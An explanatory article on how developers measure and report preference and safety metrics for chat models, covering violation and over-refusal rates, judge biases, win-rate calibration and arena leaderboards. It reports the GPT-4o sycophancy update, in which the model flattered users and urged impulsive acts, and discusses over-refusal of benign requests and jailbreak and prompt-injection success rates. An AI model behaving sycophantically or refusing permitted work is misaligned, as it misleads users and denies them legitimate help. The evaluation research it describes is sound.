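# Reporting preference and safety metrics together for AI models, and how averages hide rare failures

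## What preference and safety metrics measure, and why neither is enough alone

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that answers requests (prompts) that people type. Before releasing a new one, a company measures both preference and safety. Preference metrics measure how much people like the model's answers, usually compared with those of an older or competing model. Safety metrics measure how often the model does something the company has forbidden, such as helping a user make a weapon, and how much effort a hostile user needs to make it do so. Companies often report these figures separately and as averages over many prompts, and both practices can mislead. A model can look safe because it refuses nearly everything, or popular because it flatters its users, and even a good average can hide a few very harmful answers.

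### From base model to release candidate

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues but has not yet been trained to answer people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model on a broad collection of good answers written by people and existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a group of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes the model more likely to write highly rated ones. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour (its Model Spec) and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

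People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a separate reward model to stand in for them. Human raters see pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes the reward as a function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number. The raters are often contract workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

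A reward model predicts its raters' preferences imperfectly, and the harm from its errors depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for its scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats the strength of this optimization as adjustable. During training, stronger optimization moves the model further from the base model and towards answers with high scores. After training, a developer can optimize by generating N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the winning scores more extreme, so the answer kept is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

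A judge is a person or model that labels an answer, for instance as unsafe, as a refusal, or as better than another answer. Models do much of this labelling because there are so many answers to judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to label misbehaviour in both real and simulated conversations. A model judge's labels need to be checked against people's. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) relied mainly on GPT-5.1 to spot needless refusals, but also had human annotators judge the answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts that GPT-5.1 judged too. The researchers hid the models' names and shuffled the answers so that neither the annotators nor GPT-5.1 could favour a known system.

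A judge labels an answer "unsafe" by applying the developer's written safety policy, and the policy's category names don't show exactly what it forbids. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's testing at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company's gore policy forbids graphic or gratuitous gore but does not cover violent role-play, and that a different rule covers practical help with violence. OpenAI also applies stricter limits on gore and sexual content to users it believes are under 18, so the same answer can be acceptable for one reader and a violation for another. A violation rate therefore depends on the particular policy used to judge the answers. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards because its policies, judges and test sets change over time.

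### A metric is a rate over some set of prompts

To get a violation rate, a tester runs the model on n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, collects the answers y₁, …, yₙ, and has a judge give each answer a label J, which is 1 if the answer breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. The rate is the mean of the labels:

V = (1/n) · Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The choice of prompts affects the result of this formula as directly as the model does. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, scored 0.948 for avoiding unsafe output on one set of prompts about sexual content, which means that about 5.2% of its answers broke the policy. On another set, OpenAI estimated that the model violated the sexual-content rules in 0.07% of conversation turns. The first rate is roughly seventy times the second. Both are useful, but they measure different things because they come from different kinds of prompt set.

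A representative set is a sample that matches real use. For the 0.07% estimate, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removed the last answer, had the new model write a replacement and labelled the result. This procedure, called deployment simulation, lets a developer estimate how often a failure is likely to happen once people are using the model, but it works poorly for studying rare failures closely. OpenAI estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, so a sample of 10,000 turns would contain, on average, fewer than one.

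Developers build a hard-case set from prompts on which models tend to fail. The 5.2% came from one that OpenAI built from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers. Such a set produces enough failures for a developer to measure whether a new version handles known difficulties better than the last one did. It does not show how common those failures are, as OpenAI notes beside the scores.

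An attack set consists of an adversary's attempts to break a model. Some are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model give help its rules forbid. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file to make a model reading it abandon its user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a fixed list of jailbreaks and for automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies during a conversation. It also includes an outside test with 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures indicate how well a model resists an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not how many such attackers there are.

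Mixing up the sets leads to wrong forecasts. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real frequency of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one OpenAI model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases, and the hard-case sets did so in 7, which is about chance. The sample is small, but a later release showed the same gap. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on the ChatGPT versions of the model, the share of safe replies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. The company's online experiments with users showed no increase in bad answers on the subject. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity. The online result does not justify dismissing the drop, since the people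 at risk in such conversations may be too few to affect an online figure.

Hard-case and attack sets can also bias comparisons between models. If testers collect prompts on which older models failed, the older models start at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed list of jailbreaks. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than GPT-6 Astra because the attacks were aimed at earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. That guards against a model scoring well only because it has learned to recognise familiar attacks, but it probably does not remove the bias against older models.

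### Two useless models with perfect scores

A model can have a perfect score on one metric and still be one that no company could responsibly release. For example, a model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" has a policy-violation rate of zero on any set of prompts, and no jailbreak will work on it. If a model instead does whatever anyone asks, its over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, is also zero.

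A model that ignores the prompt and refuses at random with probability p falls between the two extremes. Its over-refusal rate on legitimate requests is p, and its violation rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with, is 1 − p, so the two rates always add up to 1. By raising p to 0.99, a developer could advertise a violation rate of 1% for a model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Readers can see that a model does tell them apart only if both rates are reported and their sum is well below 1.

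Real models show milder forms of both faults. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a safety metric that counts a polite refusal as a safe answer, and acknowledges that such a metric cannot detect over-refusal. It therefore measures refusals separately, and reports a rate of 1.33% for the untreated base model, Mistral-7B. The rate was low because the model had no safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several training methods and finds a trade-off between the two faults. SafeChain lowered refusals of benign requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while R2D refused most harmful requests and often many more benign ones.

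The rewards a developer uses in training determine which way a model drifts. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a method for training search agents, models that look things up before they answer, with one reward for safety and another for helpfulness. The agent refused fewer than 15% of 300 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. When the researchers removed the helpfulness reward, the refusal rate more than doubled.

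A score that combines the two rates should always be reported alongside them, because a model that refuses everything can still score well. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* combines them with the F1 score, treating each refusal as a prediction that the request is harmful. Recall (R) is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, precision (P) is the share of its refusals that fall on harmful requests, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is convenient for ranking methods on one fixed test, but a model that refuses every request has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of harmful prompts in the test. Its F1 is about 0.67 if half the prompts are harmful and about 0.95 if nine in ten are.

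Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a good example of the pair. The company tested one model on harmful and benign prompts that covered the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests first with no added instructions, then with the standing instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Configuration | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
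|---|---|---|
| API, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| claude.ai, with standing instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The instructions removed about nine-tenths of the answers that Anthropic's judges had marked as harmful, but they also made the model needlessly refuse about one in 300 benign prompts. Most readers would accept that tradeoff, but they would miss it if they saw only the left-hand column, and would think the model had got worse if they saw only the right-hand column. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, with a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improves on its predecessors in both.

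Even together, the two rates can miss bad answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal* points out that an answer that is not a refusal may still be wrong, unhelpful or incomplete. If a model answered every request with a bland paragraph on a related subject, it would break no rules, and a judge that looked only for the usual refusal phrases would find none. But people comparing its answers with a competent model's would quickly reject them. A safety report therefore also needs a preference metric, such as the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a named baseline's.

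### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference metrics can also miss faults, as OpenAI discovered in public with sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines sycophancy as optimising for a user's approval at the expense of truth, safety or the limits of the model's proper role.

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In spring 2025 the company prepared an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also judged that the thumbs data had probably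 made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which run the model on stored prompts without involving users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They raised concerns about tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related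 subjects, but its release process did not test for it.

OpenAI launched the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its account of May 2, the company called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Researchers who spoke to Fortune (2025) described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

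Earlier findings help explain the favourable A/B test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites evidence that both people and preference models give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, and that training on such ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal and then used them as part of the test, so a model that had learned to please users would pass. The paper also offers a partly different explanation of why models give way on matters of fact. They revise their answers towards other sources in the conversation too, often more readily than towards the user, so they may generally give too much weight to whatever the conversation contains. Under either explanation, a measure of approval will not reveal the fault, because users approve of the faulty answers.

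The GPT-4o problem was a case of a missing metric, which is a different fault from measuring the right thing but letting the average hide a few severe failures. A closer look at the spread of the thumbs data would not have exposed the problem, because many of the worst answers probably scored well, so someone had to decide to measure sycophancy. Printing OpenAI's preference and safety results side by side would not have been enough either, since both looked acceptable.

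### The minimum set of numbers

A report on a chat model needs at least the six numbers below, each with the set of prompts used to measure it. A violation rate covers only the rules that someone has written a test for. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had no prompts to test for it. The report should therefore list the tested behaviours alongside the rate.

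| Number | What it is | Prompts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a named baseline's answer to the same prompt | Representative prompts that developers used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it |
| Calibrated score | A reward model's score after an adjustment that ties it to a known human rating or probability | The same prompts, with human ratings for a sample of the answers |
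| Policy-violation rate | Share of answers that break the developer's written safety rules | A representative set and a hard-case set, with a separate figure for each |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of legitimate requests that the model refuses | Legitimate requests, including many on sensitive subjects |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that produce the forbidden result, for a stated number of attempts | An attack set |
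| Tail measure | A figure for the worst cases alone, such as the average harm among the worst 1% | Any of the three kinds of set, with a severity rating for each failure |

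## How to measure a held-out win rate

The win rate compares a new model's answers with those of a baseline, which is usually the model that the new one would replace, or a competitor. Mathematically it is an expectation, an average over everything that can vary:

W = E[ s(x, a, b) ]

Here x is a prompt drawn from a stated population, a is an answer sampled from the new model, and b is one sampled from the baseline. The score s is 1 if a randomly chosen rater prefers a, 0 if the rater prefers b, and ½ if the rater has no preference. W depends on the prompts, the baseline and the raters, so a win rate of 65% means little unless its author specifies all three.

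The definition of a win rate has to include the rater because people disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference on a single prompt as the probability that a randomly chosen rater favours one of the two answers. A win rate of 60% could come from a model that 60% of raters prefer on every prompt, or from one that all raters prefer on 60% of prompts and reject on the rest. The second model has a weakness that its developer could find and fix, but the two cases look the same when each prompt has only one rating.

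### The procedure

The developer first sets aside prompts that match real use, and keeps them out of both training and the choice between versions. It is easy to let them influence the choice of version without noticing. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) mostly followed good practice in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. They used a new method to train on one part of a public dataset, tested on a separate part with 1,500 examples, and reported a win rate of 65.9% against the model they had started from. That figure matches the highest of the win rates they give for three training settings (64.8%, 65.9% and 64.7%). If those scores guided the choice of setting, the test prompts were not strictly held out, although the effect would be small because the scores differ by only about one point.

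The next step is to name the baseline, including its exact version. It also helps to put some answers of known quality through the same comparison. Jindal and colleagues did this with answers that their dataset had marked as good or bad. Against the same baseline, the good answers won 70.1% of the time and the bad ones 47.3%, so the 65.9% win rate is close to that of the good answers. The bad answers still won nearly half the time, which is a little worrying because it suggests that the baseline was weak or the judge was lenient.

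Both models then answer every prompt with the same standing instructions, sampling randomness, length limit and access to tools. If the product will run with particular instructions, the test should use them. The same version number does not guarantee the same settings, because a company can change the instructions or length limit without changing the model.

A human or model judge then compares each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. A model judge should see every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its instructions should stay fixed. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve model judges with three wordings of the same instructions. The same judge agreed best with people under all three wordings in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

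The developer should decide how to count ties before the test starts. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons in 100, ties 20 and loses 30. Its win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, 62.5% if ties are dropped, and 50% if only outright wins count. Counting a tie as half a win is the usual choice and fits the definition above, but the report should also give the share of ties. Model judges give a poor estimate of that share because they declare ties far less often than people do.

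Finally, the win rate needs a confidence interval. For a rate w measured on n prompts, the 95% interval is roughly w ± 1.96 · √(w(1 − w)/n). A rate of 58% on 1,000 prompts has an interval of about ±3 points, and narrowing it to ±2 takes about 2,400 prompts. Judging a pair in both orders does not double n, because both verdicts concern the same answers. Jindal and colleagues used the bootstrap, which recalculates the win rate on many random resamples of the data, and got a 90% interval of 63.7% to 68.0%.

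These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the judge is biased towards one of the models, adding prompts will narrow the interval but won't remove the bias.

### Order, length and family

Model judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and compared the verdicts with human ones on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When shown a pair in both orders, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of cases on average, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. This share ranged from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer.

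Judging each pair in both orders mostly cancels a judge's consistent bias towards one position, because each model gets the favoured position once. It cannot recover a real preference when the verdict flips with the order. Those pairs count as half a win for each model and pull the win rate towards 50%. Li and colleagues found that training judges to give a probability instead of a single verdict made them more consistent, with gains of 7% to 81% depending on the comparison. However, the training labels came from another model playing various personas, so these gains do not show that the judges had learned what people prefer.

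Length is harder to deal with, because people like longer answers too. In the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, human annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and model judges 64.9%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans disappeared when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. If a new model writes much longer answers than the baseline, a model judge is therefore likely to overstate its win rate. Reporting both models' average lengths, and a separate win rate for pairs of similar length, lets readers see how much of the lead might come from length.

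Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a similar pattern among newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, but the study had no completed physician ratings to check this.

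Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model or its relatives, but researchers disagree about how to measure this. The simplest measure, how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's, is misleading because it also depends on how good the answers are. In Ansari and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer 99.4% of the time, mostly because its answers were good. The eight judges together also ranked it first by a wide margin. The two Qwen models preferred their own answers in only 18.8% and 30.2% of comparisons, which makes them look unbiased or even biased against themselves.

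Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This included both Qwen models, which lost most of their comparisons. The answers were shown without their writers' names, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so hiding them does little to prevent it.

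Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier researchers mistook models' confusion for favouritism towards their own answers. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. To check, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one and counted how often the judge voted for the replacement. This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was 20 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's.

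The two results are compatible. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models, and looked only at answers that were wrong or worse than the alternative. Ansari and colleagues included good answers, where a judge might favour its own because they match the style it rates highly. When measuring a win rate, the cause matters little, since a shared preference for a style distorts the result as much as favouritism would. The safest choice is a judge from a different model family from both models being compared.

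Using a panel of several judges may not help much. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, and their majority vote was no better than the best single judge. A persuasive explanation doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right, either. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers could still infer that verdict from 87% of the written explanations, so the explanations coherently supported the mistake. A developer can find out how often a judge is wrong only by comparing its verdicts with people's.

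### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people have labelled some of the pairs, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of the new model's true wins, as people see them, that the judge also counts as wins. Specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge also counts as losses. If the true win rate is θ, the judge will report a rate p made up of the wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins:

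p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity reports a win rate of 58%. The corrected rate is (0.58 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.60, or 55%. The judge inflated the result because it misclassified losses as wins more often than wins as losses. A bias toward the new model's longer answers could cause this.

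The correction comes from medical screening, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model judges and derived a confidence interval. Dividing by 0.60 magnifies the uncertainty as well as the signal. With 1,000 prompts, the ±3 points around the raw 58% become about ±5 points around the corrected 55%, even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, the developer estimates those rates from a limited set of human labels, called the calibration sample, which adds more uncertainty. The table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to this example, with the human labels divided equally between wins and losses.

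| Method | Human labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on 1,000 prompts, corrected with exactly known error rates | n/a | 55% ± 5 |
| Judge on 1,000 prompts, corrected with a calibration sample | 1,000 | 55% ± 6.5 |
| Judge on 1,000 prompts, corrected with a calibration sample | 200 | 55% ± 10 |
| People alone | 200 | 55% ± 7 |

With 200 labels, the developer would do better to drop the model judge and use the human verdicts directly. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge can beat the same number of human labels, even with unlimited prompts. They checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers. None was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

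The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues took six older models whose win rates were known from Chatbot Arena votes and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. They randomly split the pairs 100 times, using a tenth for calibration and the rest for testing. The raw win rates were off for all six models, and the corrected ones were close to the human result. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, depending on the model, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

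A noisy correction can also make a good judge's rankings less accurate. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put the six models in the right order in 86% of the trials, and its corrected verdicts did so in 46%. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs for calibration instead of 10%, correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never produced the right order, and the corrected ones did in 37% of the trials.

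The formula also depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate on the test as in the calibration sample. The new model's win rate can differ between the two, but the judge's error rates may change if the answers are longer or in a different style. A calibration sample from last year's model is therefore risky. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers. Ties require a version of the formula with three outcomes, which needs more human labels. For events much rarer than a win, such as policy violations, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even when the false-alarm rate is small.

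### From many pairings to one rating

A win rate compares two models. With dozens of models, a simple average of each one's wins would reward whichever had faced the weakest opponents. The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving each model i a single rating Rᵢ, and assuming that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the scale used in chess, the formula is:

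P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common.

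In the worked example, a 58% win rate equals a 56-point lead and the corrected 55% equals a 35-point lead, so an uncorrected judge can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that even in rankings based on human votes, removing a very small number of votes can change which model comes first. Reports should therefore give intervals for ratings as well as win rates.

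Using a single rating also assumes that a model is equally strong at every task. If one model is better at programming and another at writing letters, their ratings depend on how many people asked for each. For a release decision, a direct win rate against the current model on the product's own prompts is easier to interpret.

### Public arenas

Chatbot Arena is the best-known source of such ratings. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote. Developers like these ratings because they come from many real people, and often quote them when launching a model.

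Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these votes and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the lead-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. For a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts, that is about 3 percentage points, enough to make a model no better than the baseline look modestly better.

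The companies also received unequal amounts of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the votes and prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that trains on Arena prompts can therefore rise in the ranking by learning what Arena visitors ask and like, which may differ from what its own customers want.

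The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings are reliable only if models remain connected through shared opponents and conditions stay similar, and removing models while the mix of prompts changes undermines both.

Several employees of Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, co-wrote the study and disclose their affiliation. The study's main proposal, that the site should publish every score and set a public limit on private variants, is still sound. A developer quoting an arena rating can follow the same principle by stating how many variants it tested and whether the released model is exactly the one that earned the score.

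### When both answers are bad

A win rate measures which answer people prefer, not whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express this with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the answers' quality as qₐ and q_b, and finds any answer below a threshold r unacceptable. The voter prefers A if qₐ is greater than q_b, and rejects both if both fall below r. The threshold doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, so on a ten-point scale with a threshold of 5, answers worth 3 and 2 produce the same preference as answers worth 9 and 8.

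Raters often find both answers bad. Of 1,795,852 Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, 17.0% were "both are bad", and another 18.7% were ties. If a developer offers only A, B and tie, dissatisfied raters have to choose the less bad answer or call a tie, and a tie between two useless answers counts for the same half point as a tie between two excellent ones. Bradley–Terry ratings have the same limitation, because adding 100 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. A high rating only means that a model is better than the others.

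The share of answers that raters call acceptable can fall even when a model has not changed because, as Chen and colleagues found, people's standards rise. For a given pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among individual voters, as far as the researchers could follow them by network address, and controlling for the kind of prompt made little difference. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024.

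Relative preferences thus seem to keep their meaning over time better than absolute ratings. An acceptability rate from last year is not directly comparable with one from this year, and an unchanged product will appear to get worse. Chen and colleagues suggest including pairs of answers from unchanged models in every round of rating. When they used other models' pairs to estimate the drift and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

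### Large losses and harm to others

Every loss lowers a win rate by the same amount, however bad the losing answer was. Suppose a model wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and in one of its 400 losses it tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. If it had lost that comparison because of a clumsy sentence instead, the win rate would still be 60%. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer helps a little, but only if they recognise the danger. A rater who does not know the correct dose may even choose the dangerous answer because it sounds more confident.

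The score also includes only what matters to the rater. A person who asks for help with a fraudulent letter will prefer a convincing letter to a refusal, and the score doesn't count the victim's preference. Similarly, when users enjoy flattery, as in the GPT-4o case, the score leaves out any friends or relatives who have to live with the decisions it encourages.

Ordinary preference prompts give raters little basis for judging harm. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked annotators which of two answers was less harmful, 94.6% of the verdicts were ties, compared with 13.8% for overall quality. The prompts came mostly from general collections of everyday requests, and the researchers excluded refusals. A model could win easily on prompts like these and still answer dangerous requests that the test set doesn't include.

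## How to calibrate reward-model scores

A win rate does not show whether either answer is good. A reward model gives every answer a score, but the raw scores don't show this either. Because of how reward models are trained, an average score of 2.3 could belong to an excellent model or a terrible one.

### Why raw scores have no fixed meaning

In each training pair, raters have preferred an answer y⁺ to another answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the following loss as small as possible, in the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026):

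loss = average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Applying it to the score gap between two answers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a rating for each answer instead of each model.

The loss depends only on the gap. If we add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, it cancels out:

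(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant added to a reward model's scores can differ for every prompt, and no amount of preference data can determine it. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 3 and 2, and two answers to a tax question at 0 and −1. A second reward model that scored the cooking answers at −8 and −9 and the tax answers at 40 and 39 would fit the raters' choices equally well. Neither set of scores shows whether the model being scored is better at cooking or at tax.

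The scale of the scores does affect the loss, because doubling every score makes the predictions more confident. But the learned scale reflects how consistently the raters chose, not how much better one answer was. If every label favours the higher-scoring answer, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between scores. To make reward models comparable, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero, then rescaled the scores to fit a separate set of labels.

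Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. Using 948 answers from real conversations, they measured how often an answer that users had received well outscored one received badly, usually to a different prompt. Reward models trained on pairs did clearly worse than the researchers' own model, which was trained on user reactions sorted into four levels of satisfaction. The test somewhat favoured their model, because the same procedure was used to label the test answers and the model's training data.

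One legitimate use of raw scores is to compare the averages of two models that answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The difference is still hard to interpret, because a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. A model that scores 0.1 higher than the other on nine prompts and 5 lower on the tenth has the lower average, despite winning 90% of the comparisons.

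### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use "calibrated" for at least three properties of a score, so a report needs to specify which one applies. Suppose a new model's answer scores 1.4 and the baseline's answer to the same prompt scores 0.6.

In the first sense, the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0.8 gives σ(0.8), or 69%. The reward model is calibrated if raters really do choose the first answer in 69% of the pairs for which it predicts 69%, and likewise for every other prediction. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts n pairs into bins by predicted probability, finds the difference between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and averages these differences, giving bigger bins more weight:

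ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |observedₘ − predictedₘ|

For example, if 60 pairs have an average prediction of 60% and an observed share of 55%, and another 40 have an average prediction of 90% and an observed share of 80%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. A developer can often reduce the ECE by fitting two numbers, a and b, and using σ(a · gap + b) as the prediction. Peng and colleagues fitted these numbers on half of a benchmark's pairs and tested them on the other half. Their reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older model, ArmoRM.

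A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero if the tester includes every pair in both orders. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate on a common benchmark, but the match was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise formatting rules. They suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide on these prompts because one small mistake can ruin an answer.

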